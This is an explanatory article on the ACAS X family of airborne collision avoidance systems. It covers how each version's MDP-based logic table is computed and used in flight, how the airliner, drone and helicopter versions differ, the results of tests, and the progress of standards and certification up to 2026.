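# ACAS X: its versions, their standards, and the role of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory

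## What is ACAS X, and how does it decide what to tell a pilot?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of onboard systems that detect an impending collision and give an instruction to avoid it. It is the intended successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which large airliners have had to carry since the 1990s, and it extends similar protection to drones and helicopters. ACAS X bases its instructions on a large table of numbers that a computer calculates long before any flight, whereas TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote by hand.

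The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, sponsored the system and developed it with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the MITRE Corporation and others, according to APL's web page *ACAS X*. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), worked on the underlying method at Lincoln Laboratory before joining Stanford.

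Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes the earlier ones. Airspace designers separate traffic in advance, for instance by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. Air traffic controllers then issue instructions, and where no controller is separating the traffic, pilots look out of the window for other aircraft. The collision avoidance equipment on board matters when these layers fail, mostly in the final minute before a collision. It works independently of the controllers, so that one mistake on the ground does not make both fail. Congress made such equipment compulsory after two airliner collisions in California, one over San Diego in 1978 that killed 144 people and one over Cerritos in 1986 that killed 82.

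The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is the intruder. A traffic advisory (TA) warns the pilot that another aircraft is near but does not require a manoeuvre. The pilot hears "Traffic, traffic" and starts looking for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to manoeuvre, or not to manoeuvre, in a stated way, such as "Climb, climb" or "do not descend".

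Safety figures are based on near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Analysts count NMACs instead of actual collisions because a simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a real collision. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system reduces the risk of an NMAC by 90%.

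### TCAS II and its limits

TCAS II sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out range and altitude from the replies, and extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it alerts the pilot.

TCAS II then chooses the RA in two steps. First, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach, with a strong bias against making the two aircraft cross altitudes. Second, it picks the weakest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. Limiting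 the climb to 500 feet per minute or stopping it would not give enough separation, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS II tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute rather than 2,500.

In earlier modelling that the same article cites, TCAS II cuts the estimated risk of collision about 8-fold when one aircraft carries it and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews obey it (risk ratios of roughly 0.125 and 0.016).

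The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why the condition about obeying matters. TCAS II told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's contrary instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that reversing the obedient crew's advisory would have prevented the accident, but the rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later patched this case, but fixing the broader weakness, that TCAS II assumed a single future for each aircraft, required a different design.

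Straight-line prediction also produces nuisance alerts. It doesn't allow for aircraft deviating from their predicted paths, so the designers had to enlarge the zone around the ownship that counts as dangerous, and plenty of harmless traffic flies through it. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. In several years of American monitoring, just over half of the recorded RAs involved aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically while their pilots kept separation by eye. Pilots who keep hearing nuisance alerts may stop trusting the system's instructions, and closer spacing in future airspace would make the problem worse.

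By then, the rules were very hard to change. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) describe heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost", and a repair to one part of the threat logic that unexpectedly affected other parts. They proposed that engineers debate the models of aircraft, pilots and sensors, and let a computer derive the logic.

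### Calculating the table

Instead of projecting a single straight line, ACAS X considers all the possible futures and weights each by its likelihood. It inherits this approach from *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011). The alternative of searching for any possible manoeuvre that ends in an NMAC alerts far too often, since almost any nearby aircraft could in principle turn towards the ownship.

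ACAS X uses a mathematical framework called a Markov decision process. At each step, the system chooses an action, which incurs a cost and leads to a new state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The designers must specify the states, actions, probabilities and costs.

For advisories to climb or descend, the state consists of five quantities:

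- the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- the ownship's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation
- the advisory already in force

The fourth item reduces all of the horizontal geometry to a single countdown, because a vertical advisory cannot change that geometry and each further variable would multiply the size of the table. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) gives the grid for an early prototype: 31 altitude differences, 25 values for each aircraft's vertical speed, 41 seconds of countdown and 19 advisory states, or about 15 million combinations. Some versions for drones and helicopters also issue turn advisories, using horizontal logic that mirrors the vertical logic. Its state holds the range, the bearing, the relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and the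 time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The actions are the available RAs, plus the option of staying silent.

The probabilities describe what each aircraft may do in the next second. In Asmar's prototype, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. The ownship does the same when its pilot is not following an advisory. TCAS II assumes that the pilot responds to an advisory after exactly five seconds, while the prototype gives the pilot a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but the calculation also accounts for quick and very slow responses.

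The costs reflect the designers' priorities. Asmar lists a cost of 0.65 for an NMAC, 0.008 for reversing an advisory and 0.005 for strengthening one, so one NMAC counts as much as about eighty reversals. The development team tuned these numbers, rather than measuring them, over repeated rounds of simulation until the resulting behaviour looked both safe and tolerable to pilots. ACAS X therefore still relies on human judgement, but that judgement is now concentrated in the models and a short list of penalties instead of being spread over thousands of interacting rules.

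A technique called dynamic programming turns these ingredients into a table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. At a countdown of zero the answer is immediate: states inside the NMAC volume carry the large penalty and the others do not. One second earlier, the computer takes each state and each advisory in turn, uses the probabilities to find where the aircraft might be a second later, and averages the costs of those places. In symbols,

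J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J(s′, a′)

Here J(s, a) is the expected total penalty for advisory a in state s, C is the immediate penalty, and T is the probability of moving to the next state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is the expected total penalty for the best advisory a′ in s′. Once the computer has finished every state at one second, it moves back to two seconds, and so on to the edge of the grid. The stored values of J are the logic table.

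The method accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them one by one. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that there are more trajectories than particles in the universe, yet in 2012 an ordinary desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes and produced a table of roughly 300 megabytes.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and the possible collision is still some way off, the optimised logic often issues no advisory, because random drift will probably carry the ownship a little above or below the intruder, and an advisory issued after that is less likely to need reversing. In some cases the logic directs an aircraft below the intruder to climb through the intruder's altitude, because too little time remains to pass underneath.

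### Reading the table in flight

Transponders round off the altitude they report, and bearing measurements are poor, so ACAS X cannot know the current state exactly. If it could, it would look up that state, interpolating between grid points where necessary, and issue the advisory with the lowest cost. Instead, it keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, which engineers call a belief state, and updates it once a second with each new measurement. To choose an advisory, it multiplies each stored cost by the probability of the corresponding state, adds up the results for each advisory, and picks the one with the lowest total. This procedure is called QMDP.

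An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the only doubt is whether the intruder is slightly above the ownship or slightly below.

| | Climb | Descend | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cost if the intruder is above | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Stored cost if the intruder is below | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected cost, 70% chance it is above | 7.3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Expected cost, 50% chance it is above | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

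At 70%, climbing has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and descending has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so the system tells the pilot to descend. At 50%, each manoeuvre has an expected cost of 5.5 and silence has a cost of 5, so the system waits for another measurement. With these numbers, it switches from silence to a descend advisory at about 56%.

A simpler rule would pick the most likely state and act as if it were true. If that state had a probability of only 51% and descending were safe in it, the rule would advise a descent, despite an almost even chance of sending the ownship towards the intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also object that the rule ignores the danger altogether when a safe state is only slightly more probable than an unsafe one.

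One weakness of QMDP is that its stored costs assume the system will know the state exactly from the next second onwards. In the example, the cost of 5 for silence is correct only if the next measurement shows whether the intruder is above or below. If the measurements stay ambiguous, the true cost of waiting is higher. QMDP also does not account for whether an action would improve the system's view of the intruder. A drone with a forward-facing camera might benefit from turning to keep an intruder in sight, but QMDP would count only the separation the turn creates.

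How much this approximation matters depends on the sensor. Kochenderfer and colleagues judged in 2010 that the choice of advisory has a negligible effect on what the system can detect from transponder replies and satellite-based position reports, which makes the approximation reasonable for airliners. It is harder to justify for sensors with a limited field of view. For those, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, which includes the uncertainty in the planning itself, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*. Solving such a problem exactly usually takes too much computation to be feasible.

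Some requirements do not fit into the table, often because they depend on history that the state leaves out. For these, ACAS X adds online costs to the looked-up values during flight. In Asmar's prototype, an infinite cost blocked every RA near the ground. The block lifted when the aircraft climbed through 1,100 feet and returned only when it descended below 900 feet, so that small changes in altitude would not repeatedly turn advisories on and off. Another online cost discouraged changing the advisory within ten seconds of the previous change.

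### Two systems at once, and several intruders

When two aircraft both carry a collision avoidance system, each system could tell its pilot to climb. ACAS X prevents this the same way TCAS II does, so the two systems can also work with each other. Every aircraft has a unique transponder address, and the one with the lower address leads. If the leader's advisory is to climb, it sends "do not climb" to the follower, which then puts a prohibitive online cost on every upward advisory.

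Asmar tested the idea on about 1.3 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried the prototype. The risk ratio was 0.053 without coordination and 0.0019 with the best version of coordination that left the table unchanged, compared with 0.0025 for two aircraft with TCAS II. NMACs that would not have happened without a collision avoidance system were still rare, but they were nearly twice as frequent with the prototype as with TCAS II. When the leader's pilot ignored every advisory, a situation similar to Überlingen, the risk ratio rose to 0.027 for the prototype and 0.058 for TCAS II.

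Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs and descents. It is always right for one aircraft to climb while the other descends, but the right combination of turns depends on how the aircraft are approaching each other. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn the same way, for example to their own right. An aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. When paths cross, the right choice is less clear. The version for large drones therefore looks up its coordination message in a second table, which its designers optimised for that purpose.

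Encounters with several intruders are rare, and adding every extra aircraft to the state would make the table far too large. TCAS II picks an RA against each intruder separately, then uses more rules to reconcile them. ACAS X instead looks up the cost of each advisory against each intruder, keeps the highest cost for each advisory, and issues the advisory whose highest cost is lowest.

Asmar gives a made-up case with two intruders, in which each action is scored and lower is better. Against the first intruder, silence scores 13, climbing 11 and descending 7. Against the second, the scores are 15, 0 and 8. Adding them would favour climbing, at 11 against 15 for descending, because climbing is perfect against the second intruder, even though it is bad against the first. The worst scores for each action are 15, 11 and 8, so the rule selects descending, which is tolerable against both. Adding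 also counts the penalty for alerting once per intruder, although the pilot hears only one advisory, and that can delay an alert.

A distant aircraft could still distort the choice, so the prototype counted an intruder only if it would have issued an alert with that intruder as the only one. It could also tell a pilot to level off and pass between two aircraft, unless an intruder without a collision avoidance system was too close in altitude and not moving away fast enough. In simulated encounters with two unequipped intruders, the prototype had a 22% lower risk ratio than TCAS II and alerted 34% less often.

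## How do the versions for airliners, drones and helicopters differ?

All versions of ACAS X share the table-based design, but they differ in the aircraft they serve, the sensors they use, the manoeuvres they can command, and who carries out those manoeuvres.

| | Xa, with its option Xo | Xu | sXu | Xr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliners and others that now carry TCAS II | Large drones | Drones with a wingspan under 50 feet | Crewed and uncrewed helicopters and other vertical take-off aircraft |
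| Sensors | Transponder interrogation, ADS-B | The same, plus sensors such as radar | Depends on what the drone can carry | Transponder interrogation, ADS-B, other sensors |
| Advisories | Vertical | Vertical, turns, or both at once | Vertical, turns, or both at once | Vertical, turns, or both at once |
| Who responds | Pilot on board | Remote pilot or the drone itself | Remote pilot or the drone itself | Pilot on board or remote pilot |
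| Reported tests | Simulation, scripted flights, nine months of ordinary flying | Simulator studies, flight tests | Flight tests | Simulator studies, flight tests on a drone and a light aeroplane |

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, also lists a possible future version for light aircraft, Xp. It would only listen for ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) messages, in which an aircraft regularly transmits its own satellite-derived position. Light aircraft have the most to gain because their mid-air collision rate in the United States is about one per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for airliners, according to Katz and colleagues.

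### Airliners: Xa and Xo

Xa replaces TCAS II and issues the same advisories. These are to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, increase that rate to 2,500, level off, hold the present climb or descent, or stay within a stated vertical speed. Pilots trained on TCAS II therefore need no additional training, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for the American committee that writes the standards.

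Like TCAS II, Xa interrogates transponders, but it also has ADS-B reception as standard rather than as an option. ADS-B gives more precise positions and requires fewer interrogations, which reduces congestion on shared radio frequencies. Because a broadcast position could be wrong or fake, Xa must check it against a transponder reply before using it for collision avoidance.

Xo is for operations in which Xa would alert too often, such as landings on closely spaced parallel runways. The crew selects one aircraft, and Xo uses a table made for that operation for the selected aircraft, while Xa continues to protect against all other traffic.

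To test whether Xa is safer than TCAS II, engineers need far more near-collisions than real flying provides, so they generate them with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close. For the American models, researchers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network records which quantities depend on which others, and how strongly. One network generates the starting situation, in which higher aircraft tend to be faster, as in real traffic. The other generates the changes from one moment to the next. Together they produce realistic encounters, which a computer can replay with TCAS II, with ACAS X or with neither.

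If controllers are talking to the aircraft, their instructions link the two flight paths, so a "correlated" model generates both paths together. For pilots flying visually without a controller, an "uncorrelated" model generates each path separately. NMACs are rare even in simulation, so analysts can generate dangerous encounters more often than they would normally occur and give each one less weight in the result. The models are weakest for new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, because there is little traffic to record and modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

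*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning that produced nine successive versions of the Xa logic. The team ran the latest version and TCAS II through the same millions of encounters from the American correlated model. The risk ratio was 0.0148 for ACAS X and 0.0360 for TCAS II, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also caused half as many NMACs as TCAS II. The earlier risk ratios for TCAS II came from a separate analysis, so these two ratios are best compared only with each other.

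To refine the logic, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that a TCAS monitoring programme had recorded around busy American airports. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. The first three versions also ordered more climbs and descents than TCAS II, although they alerted less often overall, so the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

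By the ninth version, ACAS X issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS II, 53% fewer advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, and about two-thirds fewer reversals. The paper gives two figures for the overall reduction in alerts, 50% and 59%. Much of the gain came from 500-foot visual passes, which set off many TCAS II alerts; ACAS X issued 67% fewer in these encounters. Advisories that had to be strengthened rose by 6%, because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should work, whereas TCAS II often starts with a strong one and relaxes it.

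These alert figures probably make ACAS X look somewhat better than it is. The monitoring programme collected encounters in which TCAS II had alerted, so the recordings would provide little information about cases where only ACAS X would alert. The team partly covered this gap with separate models of common procedures. All the results are also for a 2013 prototype, which its own developers assessed.

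The developers then needed to check that the simulations matched reality. Katz and colleagues report two developmental flight tests with 279 scripted encounters. Scripted flights are too few, and keep aircraft too carefully separated, to measure collision risk. But the team used them to collect data for correcting its simulation tools, gather pilots' opinions of the alerts, and identify performance problems. Later, Xa flew across the United States for nine months in everyday conditions. Based on the results, the team updated the logic for TAs and adjusted the tracking algorithms, which turn sensor readings into estimates of where other aircraft are.

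### Large drones: Xu

TCAS II is designed for aircraft that can climb at 2,500 feet per minute, which many drones cannot do. Xu advises gentler climbs and descents and compensates with turns. It can also issue a "blended" advisory, such as "turn left and descend".

A drone also has no pilot on board to look out for traffic. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), the European edition of the standard, distinguishes "cooperative" aircraft, which carry equipment that reveals their position, from "non-cooperative" ones, such as a glider without a transponder. Xu must detect both, so it can use data from sensors such as airborne radar.

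Pilots normally avoid other traffic well before a collision is imminent. A drone has no pilot on board to do this, so its detect and avoid (DAA) system has a "remain well clear" function as well as a collision avoidance function. The "remain well clear" function warns early and suggests which headings and altitudes to avoid. The remote pilot then chooses a manoeuvre and, on an instrument flight, agrees it with air traffic control. The collision avoidance function acts later and commands a specific manoeuvre, which takes priority over the controller's instructions.

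Pilots used to judge for themselves what counted as "well clear", but aviation authorities had to define it numerically. Rorie, Smith and colleagues give the definition for en-route flight in *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance*. An aircraft is no longer well clear when an intruder is within 450 feet vertically and is also either within 4,000 feet horizontally or within about 35 seconds of closest approach.

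Xu provides well-clear warnings and collision avoidance in one system. A conventional DAA system issues its most urgent well-clear warning and its collision avoidance command as separate alerts. Xu merges them into a single RA, so the remote pilot doesn't have to reconcile the two. Xu can also send the RA straight to the drone's flight controls. The 2020 standard covers en-route flight but not the special requirements around airports.

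Because Xu commands turns, its coordination messages must depend on the geometry of the encounter. A leader turning right should send "do not turn right" when one aircraft is overtaking the other, but "do not turn left" when they are meeting head-on.

Xu's designers built a separate coordination table for these messages by solving a second Markov decision process, whose actions are the possible messages instead of the possible RAs. The table also covers crossing paths, where no simple rule works. In flight, the leader first looks up its own advisory in the main table, then uses the two aircraft's positions and velocities to look up the message in the coordination table.

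NASA tested Xu with remote pilots who flew a simulated drone with a mouse and keyboard. According to Smith and Rorie's *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr*, the early guidance and the RAs together made losses of well clear less severe, but the target heading changed so often that pilots risked losing trust in the turn advisories. The researchers concluded that Xu should update its turns less often and that pilots needed a quicker way to enter a manoeuvre, because the system allows them only five seconds to respond.

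Airport Technology reported that the avionics company ACSS flew Xu software that Lincoln Laboratory and APL had supplied, and used the data to validate simulation models. Neither exercise shows how much Xu reduces collision risk. Estimating that would take a large set of simulated encounters.

### Small drones: sXu

sXu extends Xu to drones with a wingspan under 50 feet. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes a system that avoids both conventional aircraft and other small drones, with obstacles and terrain nearby. Its advisories can be vertical, horizontal or blended, and the drone can respond automatically.

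Small drones vary widely in how much weight and power they can spare for sensors, so one set of equipment would not suit them all. RTCA directed the committee to work out which sensors sXu should support within those limits and to define equipment classes for different kinds of drone.

Small drones also need a different measure of safety. The standard NMAC volume reflects the size of crewed aircraft, so almost every "near collision" it counted between small drones would be harmless. Seen from the front, the volume is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high, an area of 200,000 square feet. Two airliners, treated roughly as boxes 120 feet wide and 40 feet high, touch if their centres pass within 120 feet sideways and 40 feet vertically. That is an area of 19,200 square feet, about one-tenth of the total. For two drones 5 feet wide and 1 foot high, the area in which they would touch is 20 square feet,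 or one part in 10,000.

In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues therefore derived a smaller volume from the risk of collision between aircraft that take no avoiding action. A risk ratio based on this volume measures a different event, so it would not be directly comparable with the figures for Xa. Small drones also need their own encounter models, which modellers have built from maps of infrastructure as well as flight data.

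The first sXu flight tests took place at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York, in 2018. The participants included Lincoln Laboratory, APL, the FAA's TCAS office, General Electric and Fortem Technologies. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reported that the system could detect and avoid both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. This shows that the system can work in flight, but not how often it would fail.

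### Helicopters and air taxis: Xr

Katz and colleagues group Xr with the versions for unmanned aircraft when they discuss manoeuvres, but RTCA specifies Xr for both crewed and uncrewed rotorcraft and vertical take-off aircraft, including the electric air taxis that several companies are developing. Katz and colleagues also cite the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over Washington as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

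TCAS II is poorly suited to helicopters. Its blind spots directly above and below the aircraft matter little for an aeroplane moving forwards, but a great deal for a helicopter, which can climb or descend almost vertically. It also stops issuing RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where helicopters routinely fly.

Xr comes in two configurations. The collision avoidance configuration resembles TCAS II and suits a pilot on board, who can look out for traffic. It gives TAs and RAs, and withholds advisories to descend below 750 feet above the ground. Near a landing site, the pilot switches it to give TAs only. The DAA configuration is mainly for remote pilots and adds guidance for staying well clear, which comes about 40 seconds before an RA would. It treats the ground as another intruder instead of using a fixed inhibit altitude for descents, so it can direct an aircraft lower. Near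 a landing site, it still issues vertical RAs but doesn't advise turns.

Rorie and colleagues tested both configurations in a NASA motion simulator. Six helicopter pilots each flew a simulated electric air taxi through 60 encounters, split equally between cruise, hover and the approach to landing. The table shows the results for cruise and hover.

| | Cruise | Hover |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that lost well clear, collision avoidance configuration | 25% | 67% |
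| Encounters that lost well clear, DAA configuration | 6% | 38% |
| RAs not fully followed, collision avoidance configuration | 18% | 13% |
| RAs not fully followed, DAA configuration | 11% | 46% |

The DAA configuration kept aircraft further apart, as expected, because it gives guidance earlier. Both configurations did much worse in hover, because the logic did not allow for the time an aircraft needs to leave a hover and start moving. The 46% came instead from the DAA configuration treating the ground as an intruder. As a result, it kept issuing guidance to descend at heights where pilots were unwilling to do so, and they levelled off or climbed.

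No encounter in cruise or hover ended in an NMAC, but each configuration had two NMACs in its 60 approaches. With TAs alone, pilots took an average of 23 seconds to start a manoeuvre, and sometimes did not manoeuvre at all. The DAA configuration often issued level-off advisories, which left too little vertical distance from the intruder. The researchers recommended removing level-off advisories near landing sites, allowing time to leave a hover, and adjusting the ground logic to what pilots find comfortable.

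Smith and Rorie report that the pilots' ratings were favourable overall, especially for cruise, where five of the six preferred the DAA configuration. Four objected to climbs and descents at 1,000 feet per minute and suggested 500 as the default. The pilots rarely used the guidance on changing speed, which fits earlier simulations that found speed changes of limited benefit so close to a possible collision. Six pilots are too few for precise percentages, and the study used August 2022 software with perfect sensor data and no other traffic, so it is more useful for finding design faults than for predicting how Xr will perform in service.

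TCAS II needs at least one directional antenna, which can be too large or heavy for a drone or difficult to fit on a helicopter. In later flight tests, in 2025, the equipment maker Sagetech used FAA funding to try a single non-directional antenna. Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* describes the results. A TigerShark drone flew about 140 planned encounters, nearly all against a Cessna 172. A Piper Dakota light aeroplane carried the same system through the busy airspace around Portland, Seattle and Los Angeles.

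The antenna worked well enough for Sagetech to conclude that systems such as Xr can use one. It cannot measure an intruder's direction, but the system can calculate that from ADS-B for most aircraft. Sagetech also fed the system false ADS-B positions to test whether it would reject them. It usually did, but it accepted several that it should have rejected, rejected some correct ones, and sometimes kept using a position that had failed the check.

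The advisories were less satisfactory. Turn advisories often reversed direction as the aircraft reached their closest point, and some alerts were for intruders that were a safe distance away or not approaching. Neither test aircraft was a helicopter, so the flights could not test whether Xr had overcome the problems NASA found in hover. The flights used version 4 of the software. Version 5 corrects some of the faults, and Sagetech recommended repeating the tests with it.

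## How does a version become approved equipment, and how far has each one got?

After an ACAS X standard is published, a manufacturer has to build a unit and get it approved, and each aircraft type needs approval to carry that unit. Airlines need not buy it unless an operating rule requires it. Xa has gone furthest in this process. The United States and the European Union both accept it in place of TCAS II, but neither requires it, and there is no public sign yet of an approved unit.

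### From draft to cockpit

Special Committee 147 of RTCA, an American standards organisation, and Working Group 75 of EUROCAE, its European counterpart, write the standards together. They have collaborated on ACAS X since 2013, according to RTCA. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) lists attendees from the FAA, Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE, EUROCONTROL, equipment makers such as ACSS and Thales, the American airline pilots' union, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The system's developers, its likely sellers and its regulator therefore all help write the standards.

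When a draft is ready, both organisations invite comments. The committee works through them, and RTCA's Program Management Committee then votes on publication. Delays are common. RTCA expected to publish 27 documents in 2025 but published 18, its president reports in the *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

The finished document is a set of Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS), with a DO number in America and an ED number in Europe. Volume I specifies what the equipment must do and how to test it. Volume II gives the algorithms in the programming language Julia. According to EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), manufacturers may rewrite them in another language for their own hardware, as long as the output stays the same.

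Few standards prescribe an algorithm in such detail. The European DAA standard now in preparation sets performance requirements without requiring manufacturers to implement specific code. When a standard prescribes the algorithm, one safety study can cover every manufacturer's unit, but correcting the logic means revising a document as long as RTCA's Xu standard (2020), which has 1,935 pages.

A regulator then adopts the standard, with any changes it wants. The FAA does this through a Technical Standard Order (TSO), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) through a European Technical Standard Order (ETSO). Manufacturers apply for approval of their units under the relevant order.

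The order for Xa is stricter about failures than the older orders for TCAS II, which listed only the loss of the whole function. It classifies a missing or incorrect RA as a hazardous failure and a false RA as a major one. Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), an FAA presentation, traces this change to a 2006 collision over Brazil. The pilots of one aircraft had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither crew received a warning. Software that could silently suppress an RA must now meet the second-strictest level of the usual standard for airborne software.

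An approved unit still needs separate approval for installation on each aircraft type, and the FAA publishes guidance on how to obtain it. Operating rules determine which aircraft must carry the equipment. In the United States, turbine-powered airliners over 33,000 pounds must have TCAS II or an equivalent. For international flights, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards, and its member states either follow them or formally declare that they do not.

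### Where each version stands

| | Standard | FAA documents |
|---|---|---|
| Xa and Xo | DO-385 and ED-256, October 2018; revision A, June 2023 | TSO-C219, February 2020, then TSO-C219a; installation guidance due April 2027 |
| Xu | DO-386, December 2020, and ED-275, March 2021 | Guidance on DAA for drones due June 2028 |
| sXu | Probably DO-396 | No work listed in June 2026 |
| Xr | ED-354 and an American twin, both still in draft at the last report | TSO-C211b and installation guidance planned |

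The FAA's due dates and plans in this table come from a status report by the FAA (2026), issued in June.

Xa has completed most of the regulatory steps. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) made it an alternative to TCAS II in the international standards from 3 November 2022. ICAO based this on simulations of the kind used for TCAS II, in which Xa cut the probability of an NMAC by about 20%. The developers had reported a 59% reduction for their 2013 prototype. The two figures need not conflict, because the logic had changed and the studies may have simulated different traffic. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the system that airlines would buy.

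In the United States, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists Xa among the systems that aircraft may use. European law took longer because it required version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) now allows either that version or Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers.

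In September 2023, three and a half years after TSO-C219 took effect, Maggard told manufacturers that nobody had received, or even applied for, an approval under it. The FAA had stopped taking new applications for TCAS II in March 2022, but companies can still sell units they certified earlier. Acron Aviation's *TCAS 3000SP™ Traffic Collision Avoidance System*, for instance, advertises a unit with a TCAS II approval. A bill the House of Representatives passed in April 2026 still refers to the "anticipated certification timeline" for Xa, which suggests that no unit had approval by then.

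The most likely explanation is commercial. An airline with a working TCAS II already complies with the law, so it has little reason to pay for a replacement, and manufacturers have little reason to certify one. Until 2025, an aircraft with Xa would not have met the European rule. The FAA's installation guidance is not due until April 2027, almost four years after RTCA and EUROCAE published revision A of the standard.

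Xu has had a standard, DO-386, since 2020, but its maintenance is in doubt. RTCA planned a revision A for June 2026, mainly to add the functions that drones need around airports. At the June 2025 meeting, the committee heard that the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update the standard and would only write up the changes it needed. The revision has probably stalled. EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026, but the FAA's report from that month does not include it among the documents in progress. The committee had wanted to carry improvements from Xr over to Xu, and manufacturers cannot easily add these themselves because the standard prescribes the algorithm.

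Xu's future in Europe is also undecided. The new European regulation does not require drones to carry any collision avoidance system, and according to the summary of the Xu standard on GlobalSpec, Europe will have to assess whether Xu suits its own approach to DAA. At the June 2025 meeting, a EUROCONTROL representative expected European projects to finish validating large drones in all classes of airspace by the end of 2028.

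The status of sXu is the hardest to establish. By December 2024, RTCA no longer listed the sXu standard among the documents still to be written, and it expected regulators to base TSOs on the standard. But the FAA's June 2026 report lists sXu neither as a draft nor as a published standard awaiting action, so the FAA has either finished its planned work on sXu or has none planned.

The committee is still finishing the standard for Xr. In June 2025 it described progress as slow, because the draft needed substantial changes to its displays and to its advisories near the ground, where NASA's helicopter pilots had also found problems. More than 40 comments affecting both volumes were outstanding. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments from 23 March to 4 May 2026. The committee had aimed to finish in June, but Xr was not on RTCA's (2026) agenda for that month's approval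 meeting, and the FAA still listed it without a DO number. RTCA's remaining approval meetings that year were scheduled for 24 September and 15 December.

The FAA plans to adopt Xr through TSO-C211b, its order for DAA systems, rather than the order for Xa. The committee is also writing a companion standard for surveillance equipment, which would cover non-directional antennas like the one Sagetech flew.

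### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings about the risk. It also blamed overreliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The contributing factors included the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft.

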